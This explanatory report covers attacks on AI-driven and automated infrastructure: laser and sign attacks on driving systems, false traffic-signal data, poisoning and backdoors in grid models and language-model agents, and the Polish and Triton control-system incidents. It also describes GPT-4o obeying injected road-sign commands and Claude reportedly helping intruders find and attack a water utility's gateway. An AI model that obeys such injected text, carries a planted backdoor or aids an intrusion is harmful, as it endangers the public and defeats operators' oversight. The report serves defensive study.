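No AI was driving the car in the high-speed tests. To test the attack on a self-driving vehicle, the researchers used one controlled by Autoware, another open-source driving system. Normally the vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable mock car, but during the attack it hit the mock car, at a speed the researchers had limited to 5 km/h. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a wall that did not exist and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. Creating the false wall depended on an older type of lidar with a predictable scanning pattern. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that commercial robotaxis may have their own protections, and they warned companies before publishing.

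Attackers can also use lasers to distort a vehicle's estimate of its position. In tests on real ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports position errors of more than 4.2 metres with each of three common lidar localisation methods. That is wider than a typical lane, so a car relying on the estimate could steer into oncoming traffic while its software showed it in the correct lane.

### Written instructions in the scene

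Some experimental driving systems use vision-language models, which produce text from images and text. Developers hope these models will cope better with unusual situations, but because the models can read, an attacker can give them written instructions. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes an early finding by Goh and colleagues that a handwritten label could make an image model classify an object as whatever was written on it. It also cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text lowered accuracy by 26 per cent on average.

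In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether text on a sign could change a vehicle's actions. Plain signs often failed, so they used a program to search for wording and colours that worked across many images. On driving scenes the program had not used, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the attacker's command 82 per cent of the time with a sign and 2 per cent without one. InternVL, a smaller open model, chose it 51 per cent of the time with a sign, but also 33 per cent of the time without one.

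The researchers also printed the signs and photographed them from a small robot car with an obstacle in front of it. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed 88 per cent of the time when the sign was on the obstacle and 93 per cent when it was nearby, compared with 4 per cent when there was no sign. One answer included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but still recommended it because of the sign. In a separate simulation of a drone making an emergency landing, a sign diverted the drone to a roof covered in debris in 92 per cent of runs. Burbano and colleagues did not test a production car, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models than GPT-4o, so the rates may differ today.

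Even when an attacker changes the model's text, the vehicle may not follow it. *Commit2Drive* (2026) tested a driving model that writes a commentary and plans a path. When the researchers forced the commentary to state a particular decision, the planned path followed it in 32 per cent of cases on average. The path followed the forced text more often for accelerating, the more dangerous direction, than for slowing down (67 per cent against 13 per cent). *GridDriver* (2026) found that removing the model's explanatory sentence shortened its three-second path by less than 25 centimetres on average, although in some cases language appeared to outweigh what the cameras showed.

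Blocking all text would make such a vehicle less useful, since it may need to obey a road worker's sign. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) treats the problem as deciding which visual instructions to trust, and gives the example of a sticker on a stop sign. Authentication doesn't help much on a public street, where a car has no list of people it should obey. Burbano and colleagues argue that the system must instead judge whether an instruction suits the situation. For example, it should not follow a "proceed" instruction while pedestrians are crossing, whoever wrote it.

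### False vehicles at a traffic signal

An adaptive traffic signal adjusts its timing to current traffic. In one design, vehicles broadcast their position and speed by radio, and the controller estimates how many will arrive on each road. It then chooses green times that should keep the total delay low. An attacker can change the timing by reporting vehicles that do not exist.

Suppose a controller allows two seconds of green for each waiting car. Ten false cars on a side street would add 20 seconds to that street's green light. If 30 real cars are waiting on the main road, each would wait 20 seconds longer, a total delay of ten minutes in one cycle. The equipment would be working correctly throughout, and an operator who sees only the controller's data would see a queue that justifies the longer green light, although a camera at the junction would show that the side street was empty.

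Attackers don't necessarily need to know how a traffic signal controller makes decisions. In *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal*, Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020) consider an attacker who trains a substitute model to imitate the controller and uses that model to choose the false reports. They evaluated the method on I-SIG, an existing signal control system.

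Filters that reject suspicious reports can make traffic worse. *Detection of malicious data in vehicular ad-hoc networks for traffic signal control* (2017) compared several filters at different traffic levels. With about 500 real vehicles and 72 false ones an hour, one filter caused a longer average delay than no filter, presumably because it also rejected real vehicles. Another filter reduced the delay at every traffic level tested.

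Vehicles that act on one another's messages have a similar weakness. In simulations reported in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026), vehicles changed speed in response to false messages in every attack case. One case, which included false emergency-braking messages, produced 17 collisions that the researchers linked to the attack.

### Railways

There is much less public evidence about attacks on railway AI than on cars. Researchers are still working on the basic task of recognising what is on and around the track. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026) presents what it calls the first test suite for this task on railways, with datasets for detecting rails, objects and encroaching vegetation. *RailVQA* (2026) notes that early obstacle detectors often gave false alarms, and that many current systems do not relate what they detect to a train's speed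 and braking limits.

Railway cameras often feed AI models similar to those used in cars, so adversarial patches could plausibly affect them too. But a train follows a fixed route, and conventional signalling can keep trains apart without a camera. An attacker would gain most where AI has taken over a task that no other system checks, such as looking for people on the track. A train cannot swerve and takes a long way to stop, so an obstacle hidden from the AI could be more dangerous than on a road. If the AI detected an obstacle that wasn't there, the train could stop and strand passengers between stations, as happened in Britain in 2019 for a different reason.

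### Defences and what they cost

The vehicle experiments differed in realism and in whether the vehicle acted on the deception. None of those in the table tested a production driverless car on a public road.

| Attack | Test setting | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a sign (Wang and colleagues) | Production cars in a car park | Most cars still recognised the sign |
| Fake sign (Ma and colleagues) | Production cars; separate driving simulation | Cars recognised a false sign; emergency stops only in simulation |
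| Laser hides a pedestrian (Sato and colleagues) | Car on a private road, up to 60 km/h | Detection failed, but AI was not driving |
| Laser hides a mock car (Sato and colleagues) | Self-driving research vehicle on a private road, up to 5 km/h | The vehicle hit it |
| Written instruction (Burbano and colleagues) | Small robot car; simulated drone | The model gave a wrong command; the drone chose an unsafe roof |
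| False messages between vehicles (*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*) | Simulation | Vehicles changed speed and some collided |

The most common defence is to compare different sensors, but engineers must decide what the car does when the sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever either the camera or the lidar detects an obstacle, an attacker can stop the car by fooling just one of them. Requiring both to detect the obstacle prevents this, but then fooling one sensor is enough to hide a pedestrian. Real systems weigh their sensors in more complicated ways, but they face the same trade-off. Zhang and colleagues also describe physical objects that both cameras and lidar fail to detect.

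Remembering signs has a similar drawback, since it helps a car when a real sign is hidden but can also preserve a fake one. The car could wait for several consistent sightings before it stores a sign. This would expose many patches, which tend to work in only some frames, but it would also delay the response to real signs.

Maps can help a car detect some of the remaining fake signs. A map that gives a motorway's limit as 100 km/h casts doubt on a 5 km/h sign, but it may also contradict a real temporary sign at roadworks. The car must know its position to use the map, so an attacker who falsifies its position estimate can make it compare the sign with map data for the wrong stretch of road.

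Vehicles can also compare observations with their neighbours. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a method based on the fact that a lidar attacker can usually target only one vehicle at a time. In simulation, comparing scans from several vehicles revealed both false obstacles and real ones that the attack had hidden. The method requires the messages between vehicles to be trustworthy, but an attacker might falsify those instead.

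Sato and colleagues recommend that a car slow down when its lidar data show signs of interference. Their attack leaves a distinctive random pattern that software should be able to recognise. Slowing down gives a driver or the other sensors more time, even if the car cannot tell which reading is false. However, it gives attackers an easy way to block traffic.

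## Data poisoning and tampered models

A false meter reading or a laser aimed at a car's sensor misleads the AI only for as long as the attacker keeps it up. Data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data, has longer-lasting effects. Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025) point out in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* that poisoning can distort every later output until someone retrains the model. They add that, in power systems, researchers have studied poisoning less than attacks on live data, partly because they assumed that training data were more secure. That assumption is doubtful, since many people handle the data, and later the model, before the model reaches a control room or a car.

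### Who could corrupt a model

| Step | Who has access | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor archive | Meter owners, utility staff, intruders | Stored readings |
| Preparation | Engineers and contractors who label the data | Labels, such as "fault" or "stop sign" |
| Training | The vendor, or several companies training together | The training data or the model |
| Delivery | The vendor and its own suppliers | The finished model |
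| Update | Anyone who controls the vendor's update system | The next version |
| Retraining | Anyone who can influence new readings | What the model learns next |

An attacker can poison a model without tampering with a meter. In an example from Agah and colleagues, engineers generate training data in one program and transfer it to another, and an intruder could alter the data during the transfer.

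Companies that train a model together have to trust one another. In federated learning, each participant trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them and sends back a new version. This keeps customers' data private but prevents the server from inspecting the data behind a contribution. *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) sets up this situation with smart meters and a shared model for detecting unusual consumption. Some of its malicious participants swap the labels on their data, while others calculate the most damaging changes. The number of malicious participants matters because combining the contributions dilutes each one. If 100 sites have equal weight and the server limits the size of each contribution, a single attacker has about 1 per cent of the influence.

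Utilities also buy models that others have trained. CISA and its partner agencies say some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. They advise owners to negotiate contracts that require vendors to explain where the AI in a product comes from, report signs that it can give improper advice, and let the owner disable it.

A vendor may unknowingly pass on a backdoor. Developers often train a small "student" model to copy a larger "teacher", for instance so that it fits on a device. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) shows that a student can inherit a backdoor even if it learns only from clean images. The attacker changed only the labels on images in the teacher's training data that naturally shared some feature. The student's clean data also included images with that feature, and without them the backdoor did not reliably carry over. The models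 tested were general image classifiers, but driving software relies on similar ones.

### General damage, targeted damage and backdoors

Some poisoning makes a model less accurate. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) simulates this on a load forecaster, which predicts electricity demand, by raising or lowering a random share of past readings. Raised readings tend to make the forecaster overestimate demand, so the utility pays for power it does not need.

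Agah and colleagues poisoned neural networks that schedule power stations, which grid operators often do every 15 minutes. They assumed the attacker knew the training data and roughly how each network was designed. After poisoning, all three designs they tested produced schedules further from the cheapest one. Two also produced schedules that broke the grid's physical limits, while the third, which has those limits built in, did not. The attacker could change each demand figure by up to 75 per cent, which the researchers considered hard to spot because most values in their data were very small. Engineers at a real utility would probably notice changes that large, so the results are closer to a worst case than to what a utility should expect.

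A more careful attacker corrupts only the data about one situation, such as winter evenings or a single road junction. The model still handles everything else correctly, so its average accuracy barely changes.

A backdoor is even harder to find, because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that the attacker chose during training. For example, a model might read every stop sign correctly except those with a small blue sticker. An adversarial patch also uses a pattern, but its designer has to search for a weakness in a model that someone else trained. With a backdoor, the attacker creates the weakness, so the trigger can be much simpler.

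### A forecaster that retrains on false readings

Many utilities retrain their forecasters regularly, which lets an attacker poison the data in small steps. In an invented example, a town's demand at 6 pm on weekdays is a steady 1,000 megawatts (MW). Each weekend the utility retrains its forecaster, which sets the next 6 pm forecast halfway between the old forecast and the past week's average 6 pm reading in the archive. An alarm sounds if a stored reading differs from the forecast by more than 3 per cent.

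An attacker with access to the archive replaces the five weekday 6 pm readings, which are 3 per cent of the week's 168 hourly readings, with values 2 per cent below the current forecast. If F is this week's forecast, next week's is

½F + ½(0.98F) = 0.99F

The forecast therefore falls by 1 per cent a week.

| Week | Forecast (MW) | False reading (MW) | Difference checked by the alarm | Actual demand (MW) | True forecast error |
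|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 980 | 2% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2 | 990 | 970 | 2% | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 961 | 941 | 2% | 1,000 | 3.9% |
| 8 | 932 | 913 | 2% | 1,000 | 6.8% |
| 11 | 904 | 886 | 2% | 1,000 | 9.6% |

The alarm never sounds, because it compares each false reading with a forecast that earlier false readings have already lowered. If the utility keeps 50 MW in reserve to cover forecast errors at that hour, the reserve is too small from week 7. Even in week 11, the average error over all 168 hours of the week is only about 0.3 per cent if the other forecasts remain accurate.

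The attack would fail if someone compared the forecast with a live meter that the attacker could not alter. With the same 3 per cent threshold, this comparison would trigger an alarm in week 5. Real demand is less steady than in the example, so engineers might need a higher threshold to avoid false alarms, which would give the attacker more time before detection.

### Backdoors in grid models

In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models that forecast solar and wind output on local distribution networks. Other software uses these forecasts to schedule equipment such as batteries and car chargers. The attacker needs access twice, first to alter some of the training data and later to insert a small trigger pattern into recent readings. The researchers assume that the attacker cannot see the model's internal design or how the victim trains it. But their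 method trains a forecaster and a trigger together, which seems to fit a corrupt vendor, or someone who has broken into one, better than an outsider.

They tested the attack on four model grids with 13 to 123 buses. When the software scheduled power to minimise cost, the backdoored forecasts led to costs averaging 18.5 per cent above the best achievable, compared with 1.3 per cent for an untampered model. Voltages were outside their limits less than 1 per cent of the time on average in each of the three tasks tested, so the damage was mostly financial.

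One case study shows how such an attack could have physical effects. The triggered model overestimated solar output, so the battery did not charge enough in advance. The network then had to buy power at peak prices and cut back car charging in the evening. When the researchers ruled out cutting back charging, the software found no workable schedule.

Without the trigger, the backdoored forecaster's average error was 4 to 16 per cent higher than the untampered model's, depending on the grid, but a utility would normally have no untampered copy to compare it with. Two programs that search data for unusual patterns detected the attack no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues do not give the total share of training data they poisoned, which makes it hard to judge how much access an attacker would need.

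In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) attacked a model that detects abnormal voltages on a simulated 123-bus network. Their trigger made the model classify a real fault as normal operation. They poisoned 10 to 40 per cent of the training data, and report that the attack worked even at 10 per cent and grew stronger with more. On clean data, the backdoored model was right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for a model without the backdoor. They assumed an attacker with access to the training data or the supply chain, who could also alter readings from some devices during operation. Corrupting a tenth of a utility's training data would take broad access, which a vendor is more likely to have than someone who has broken into a few meters.

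### Backdoors in language models

Language models learn from huge collections of public web pages that almost anyone can add to. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many corrupted documents it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger phrase. The study came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and tried to make them produce gibberish after the trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough, while 100 were not.

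The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. If an attacker instead needs a roughly constant number of documents, a larger training set mainly provides more places to plant them.

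An operator would easily notice gibberish, though, and stop using the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the result does not prove that 250 documents could plant complex behaviour in a leading model, which would also be much larger than those tested. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. They did find that more training on clean text slowly weakened another backdoor, which switched the model's language from English to German.

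Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which a backdoor makes an AI agent issue an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the initial training text, then put the models through the later training with clean data. The most effective version used a trigger that can occur naturally on the target's computers, so the attacker needs no access after the model is in use. With that trigger, a model with 4 billion parameters issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of test requests. The figure was 51.9 per cent for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1 per cent for one with 0.6 billion. A rare trigger that the attacker has to insert worked for only 10.5 per cent of requests on the largest model.

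Hu and colleagues' 0.1 per cent comes to 100 million tokens, or word fragments, about 240 times as many as the 250 documents in the other study contained. They still had some success with 0.0005 per cent, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the total in those documents. A few hundred documents may therefore be enough to make a model take a harmful action occasionally, but making it do so reliably seems to require far more.

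Clean training sometimes removes a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2 per cent of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests created a backdoor that worked more than 90 per cent of the time. Later clean training on how to respond to harmful requests deactivated such a backdoor. Hu and colleagues used similar clean training with almost no effect, perhaps because it had little to do with their hidden command. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that clean training can also strengthen a backdoor. During clean reinforcement learning, the backdoor's success rate rose from 51 to 70 per cent in one setting and from 41 to 44 per cent in another. A utility that adapts a purchased model with its own clean data therefore cannot assume that this will remove a backdoor.

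None of these experiments involved a model that helps run a grid. But a backdoor in an agent that reviews outage requests, like those in California, could in principle lead it to recommend a dangerous outage to the human reviewers.

### Telling poisoning from drift

Models also lose accuracy without an attacker, through drift, which happens when conditions change and new data no longer resemble the training data. New heat pumps or a factory closure can make a load forecaster drift. In the invented example, an engineer who saw the evening forecast fall by 1 per cent a week might conclude that households were installing batteries. A fall in a fault detector's accuracy from 87 to 84 per cent would not look suspicious either.

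The usual fix for drift is to retrain the model on recent data, and CISA recommends continuously updating models with new data from the equipment. If an attacker has poisoned the recent data, retraining makes the model worse, but a utility that stops retraining will end up with an outdated model.

Engineers can sometimes tell a real change from poisoned data by checking whether it also appears in data the attacker cannot reach. If a town's evening demand has really fallen, customers' bills and power station output should show it too. This check does not help with a backdoor, which may cause no noticeable loss of accuracy until its trigger appears.

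The poisoning results described here come from simulations and test models, not from attacks on models in use at a utility, railway or car maker. Zografopoulos and colleagues cite the 2015 and 2016 attacks in Ukraine as leading real attacks on electricity grids. In those attacks, intruders disrupted the supply through control systems and did not need to corrupt a learned model. An attacker who can already open breakers has little reason to spend months poisoning a forecasting model. But the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that poisoning has not happened, because victims could easily mistake it for drift, and an untriggered backdoor leaves few traces.

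### Checks on data and models

A provenance record lists where data came from, who changed them and when. In the forecasting example, a record that the attacker could not edit would show that someone altered five readings every week after the meters had sent them. The record would not help if the attacker falsified the readings at the meters, because the archive would then match what the meters sent. For web text, a record of the source does not show whether a page is malicious. Hu and colleagues found that poisoned documents written as ordinary prose mostly worked better than those written as imitated conversations. Ordinary prose also has fewer features that an automatic filter could recognise.

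Engineers usually test a model on data held out of training. If they take the test data from the poisoned archive, the poisoned model will pass. In week 5 of the example, the forecast is within about 2 per cent of the archive's latest readings but 3.9 per cent below actual demand. Test data sealed before the attack would reveal the error, but they become outdated as real demand changes. Testing on both recent and sealed data would therefore make sense, as would investigating when a new model does well on the recent data but worse on the sealed data.

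Held-out tests rarely reveal a backdoor, because the test data would have to contain the trigger. After initial training, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored within one percentage point of clean ones on general tests. CISA advises owners to test AI on separate equipment before they connect it to a live system. This can catch an obviously faulty update before it does damage, but it would miss a dormant backdoor.

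A digital signature on an update proves that the file came from the vendor and that nobody has altered it since. This protects the model's delivery but not earlier steps. If the vendor trained the model on poisoned data, the signature on the backdoored file is still valid. In the forecasting example, the utility itself would sign a slightly worse model every week.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version of a model. CISA recommends that operators keep a known good state and backups to restore it from, but it is hard to know which version was good. A utility that discovered the problem in week 11 and went back one week would still have a forecast of about 914 MW, so it would need the model from week 1. It would also have to repair the archive, or the next retraining would bring back the error. If a vendor's model has had a backdoor from the start, every earlier version may contain it,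 and the utility would need a different model or a fallback that does not depend on the vendor's model.

### What an override can correct

An override works best against poisoning that causes visible, repeated errors. If a model underestimates 6 pm demand every evening, operators can add reserve by hand while engineers look for the cause. Operators can spot the error by comparing the forecast with actual demand, and they have time to respond because it grows over weeks.

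A backdoor gives operators no such warning. An attacker could choose a trigger that appears only in an emergency, such as a rare combination of low frequency and failed lines. The model might perform well for years, giving operators good reason to trust it. When it went wrong, they would have to recognise within minutes that its advice was bad, while also dealing with the emergency. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

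Even an operator who recognises the error may be too late to correct it. In Chen and colleagues' case study, an operator could override the evening charging schedule, but the battery would still lack the energy it should have stored earlier. With Jean and Kuniyilh's backdoor, the operator might not know there was anything to override, because the model classifies a real fault as normal operation and no alarm sounds.

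## How operators lose control of automated infrastructure

False readings and poisoned models mislead operators about what to do but leave them able to act. Attackers can also cut operators off from the equipment or send it their own commands. In the best-documented cases, they did this by damaging or reprogramming ordinary controllers, and no machine-learning model was involved.

### Kinds of lost control

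MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of the methods attackers use against industrial control systems. In what MITRE calls a loss of view, operators cannot see what their equipment is doing until someone fixes the problem at the site, for example by restarting the equipment. The equipment may keep running normally in the meantime. In a loss of control, operators cannot issue commands even after the attacker has stopped interfering. After such an attack in Ukraine in 2015, crews drove to substations and switched the power back on by hand. MITRE calls temporary interruptions "denial" of view or control.

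An attacker can also leave the operators' screens and commands working and misuse them. Manipulation of view means showing operators false information, such as falsified meter readings. Manipulation of control means changing settings or sending commands to the equipment. Attackers can also disable protective relays, which MITRE calls loss of protection, or the safety system that shuts down a dangerous process, which it calls loss of safety.

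These differences determine what an override can achieve. Suppose the pressure in a heating plant's boiler could rise to a dangerous level:

| Category | What operators notice | What an override can do |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of view | The screen is blank or frozen | It may work, but operators cannot see whether they need it |
| Manipulation of view | The screen shows normal pressure while the real pressure rises | Operators have no reason to use it |
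| Loss of control | The screen is correct, but commands have no effect | Nothing from the control room; someone has to shut off the fuel by hand |
| Manipulation of control | The burner turns up without their command | It works if they notice in time and the attacker does not reverse it |
| Loss of safety | Nothing, until the pressure passes its limit | Operators have to do the job of the automatic shutdown, and do it as quickly |

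Attackers can cause a loss of view with very simple methods. MITRE's catalogue entry *Loss of View* (2020, since updated) includes attacks on American water utilities in 2026. The attackers changed the passwords on internet-connected controllers, and the utilities could no longer monitor equipment such as water towers. TechRadar's *Hackers are using "evolved" capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports a July 2026 attack on 30 community water systems in Minnesota, with signs of Iranian involvement.

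MITRE lists operator intervention, along with safety and protection functions, among the things attackers try to block. An attacker who expects a human to step in can therefore plan for it.

### Wind and solar farms in Poland

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, an attacker sabotaged at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cybersecurity teams. The attacker's network of hijacked devices largely matched one used by a group known as Berserk Bear or Static Tundra, which the FBI and the network company Cisco had described earlier.

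Each farm feeds the grid through a substation that normally has no staff. The company that runs the local distribution network monitors and controls the substation remotely, through a small computer called a remote terminal unit. The attacker entered through remote-access devices that anyone on the internet could reach and that required only a password. Companies in the industry often use the same passwords at several sites, so one stolen password may have given the attacker access to many of them.

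The attacker then made the remote terminal units unusable by corrupting or deleting their software. At some sites, the attacker also wiped the computers that display the substation's state. At every site, the attacker reset communications equipment and gave it new passwords and unreachable network addresses, which would slow repairs. The distribution companies could no longer monitor or control the farms.

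The farms kept generating electricity after losing their link to the distribution company because their turbines and solar panels did not need continuous instructions from it. But CERT Polska warns that the attacker had enough access that they might have been able to disrupt generation too. Analyses indicate that the Polish grid would have stayed stable at the time even if all 30 farms had stopped.

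In two cases the attacker also deleted files from protective relays, which shut down and could not restart. If a fault had occurred on equipment protected by one of these relays, other protective devices would have had to disconnect it, presumably more slowly or over a wider area. Operators could not have seen this danger from the farms' output alone.

### Two heating plants

The same attacker tried to destroy data at a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Suspicious activity had begun there as early as March 2025, and someone had stolen passwords and information about the plant's industrial systems. On 29 December, security software detected changes to decoy files set up to reveal such an attack. It halted the destruction on more than 100 computers where the malicious program was already running. The attacker tried again that day with a slightly changed version,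 which the software also stopped.

A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, fared worse. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attacker reached it from a wind farm through a private mobile network that the distribution company ran and that had equipment at both sites. The network let any connected device contact any other, and one of the plant's controllers still had its factory password. CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack to use such a route, and found that many Polish organisations had set up their networks in the same way.

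The attacker spent a week exploring the plant's network, then on the morning of 29 December switched several controllers to stop mode and set a password that kept staff from restarting them. The steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down, and the plant stopped generating electricity along with its heat. In MITRE's terms, the stop command was manipulation of control, and the password turned it into a loss of control.

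Staff began repairs at about 7:30, roughly half an hour after the disruption started. They reset the controllers to their factory settings, which removed the attacker's password, and reloaded the control programs from backups. The outage was short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. However, the attacker remained active in the network until about 10:10 and might have been able to stop the controllers again.

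Resetting the controllers during the recovery erased their logs, and the manufacturer, Siemens, confirmed that nobody could retrieve them. Maintenance was under way at the plant that day, so the company at first assumed that a contractor had made a mistake, and it reported the event only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks, and it needed more than three months to work out what had happened.

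### Triton and the loss of a safety system

In 2017, attackers reprogrammed the safety system of an oil refinery, reportedly in Saudi Arabia. A refinery's ordinary control system keeps temperatures and pressures near their targets. A separate safety system, with its own sensors and controllers, shuts the process down if the temperature or pressure becomes dangerous.

The security company FireEye, which investigated the attack, reported in December 2017 that the attackers had taken over a workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. From there they used malware that FireEye named Triton to change the controllers' programs. The controllers have redundant processors that check one another, and when the check failed, the controllers went to their safe state and shut down the refinery. FireEye thought the attackers had probably caused the shutdown by accident while preparing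 to do physical damage.

In March 2022, the US Justice Department made public an indictment of an employee of a Russian defence research institute. Prosecutors alleged that the Triton malware could let a refinery run unsafely while appearing to run normally, and that the attack caused two emergency shutdowns. No court has tested these allegations at trial. If they are correct, an operator would have seen no reason to override the system until the process was already dangerous, and by then the automatic shutdown might not have worked.

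A physical key switch on the controllers might have prevented the reprogramming. The switch determines whether anyone can change their program, and according to the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, it was in the programming position during the attack. An engineer who turned the key back would have blocked the change, even without knowing about the attackers.

MITRE notes that safety systems often consist of the same elements as control systems. Someone who learns to reprogram one may therefore be able to learn to reprogram the other. At the refinery, the redundant processors exposed the attack, rather than a person watching the process.

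### What AI in the equipment would change

Neither the Polish attacks nor Triton depended on AI in the equipment. The attackers used remote-access devices, passwords and engineering workstations. A plant run by AI would still have these. Removing AI from a plant would not protect it against these methods, because fixed-rule automation is just as exposed to them.

AI could make a loss of view harder to recognise. Suppose 30 wind farms are producing a total of 480 MW when their data links fail, and a drop in the wind then cuts their output to 300 MW. An AI scheduler that continues to use the last readings would overestimate the supply by 180 MW. A person would lack the same data, but a blank screen would clearly warn them of the problem, while a forecast that fills the gap can look complete. The grid's falling frequency would reveal a shortage, but not its source.

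A learned model could also make recovery harder. Staff at the Polish heating plant needed working backups of the control programs. If the control system had included a learned model, they would also have needed a trusted copy of it. Engineers can read fixed control logic to see what an attacker changed, but they can rarely do this with a learned model.

AI would also add a possible cause for every unexplained event. A company that once blamed a contractor might blame a badly trained model, retrain it, and leave the attacker in the network. It might also search for an intruder when the model was at fault.

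But a model that monitors network traffic might have detected the attacker scanning the heating plant's network eight days before the shutdown. Simpler software could have raised the same alarm, since plant equipment usually communicates in regular patterns.

### AI as the attacker's assistant

CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote part of the program that destroyed files at a manufacturing company, which was hit on the same day as the other targets in the Polish attacks. One reason is that the comments in that part of the code were nonsensical. The code overwrote only parts of each file, apparently to save time, but it was much slower than overwriting the whole file.

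AI played a much larger part in an attack on the water and drainage utility of Monterrey, Mexico. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* summarises an investigation by Dragos, an industrial security company, and Gambit Security. The unidentified attackers targeted several Mexican government organisations in 2025 and 2026. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to explore networks, steal passwords, move between office computers and write tools, one of which had 17,000 lines of code.

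According to Dragos, Claude recognised without prompting that one system was a gateway to the utility's operational equipment and a potentially critical target. The attackers then told it to attack the gateway. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that Claude tried common passwords, which failed because the utility had chosen reasonably good ones. Dragos found no evidence that the attackers compromised the control system or saw anything behind the gateway, and it found no new methods of attacking industrial equipment.

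Help Net Security still considers it important that the gateway was identified, because many attackers who can break into an office network do not know which of its systems matter to a plant. An attacker who finds the gateway still has much to learn before they can operate the pumps behind it. WaterWorld also quotes the head of another security company, who says AI lowers the barrier to entry "almost to zero". The Monterrey attack does not support that claim, since ordinary passwords stopped it. Dragos sells protection for industrial networks and so benefits from warnings about AI, but its finding that the control system remained secure does not serve that interest.

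In August 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that attackers were preparing to target industrial controllers made by Siemens. Their advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), describes how the attackers search for controllers exposed to the internet and use AI to write scripts that pass for legitimate monitoring software. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory and program. The targets include energy and water companies, and some of the controllers perform safety functions.

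The agencies think the attackers are probably studying their targets and testing their methods to prepare for later disruption. The advisory doesn't describe any plant that the attackers have disrupted. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI also describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing. According to TechCentral.ie, Siemens says the advisory identifies no new vulnerabilities. The recommended defences are also familiar, and include keeping controllers off the internet, setting passwords and watching for unusual commands.

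The agencies say AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write such scripts, but they do not measure the reduction. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, an earlier brief by Cary and Cebul, predicted that machine learning would help advanced attackers, who might use it to model an industrial process and so fail less often. A more accurate model of the safety controllers might have helped the Triton attackers, who shut down the refinery by mistake. The Monterrey attack and the American advisory suggest that AI also helps with more basic work, such as finding targets and writing code.

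### Tests on a simulated industrial network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI can carry out a whole attack by itself. One of its simulated networks, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial site. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the exercise as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

In April 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the part that simulates ordinary office technology. The failure therefore revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.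 That version also completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, a task AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. AISI gives the model access to the network at the start, and no defenders try to stop it. The model is not penalised for triggering alarms, whereas at the large Polish heating plant an alarm led security software to halt the attack. AISI says its results do not show how well the model would perform against real, defended systems.

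Another test, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), concludes that leading AI systems cannot yet reliably carry out attacks from start to finish. But these results may soon be outdated. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

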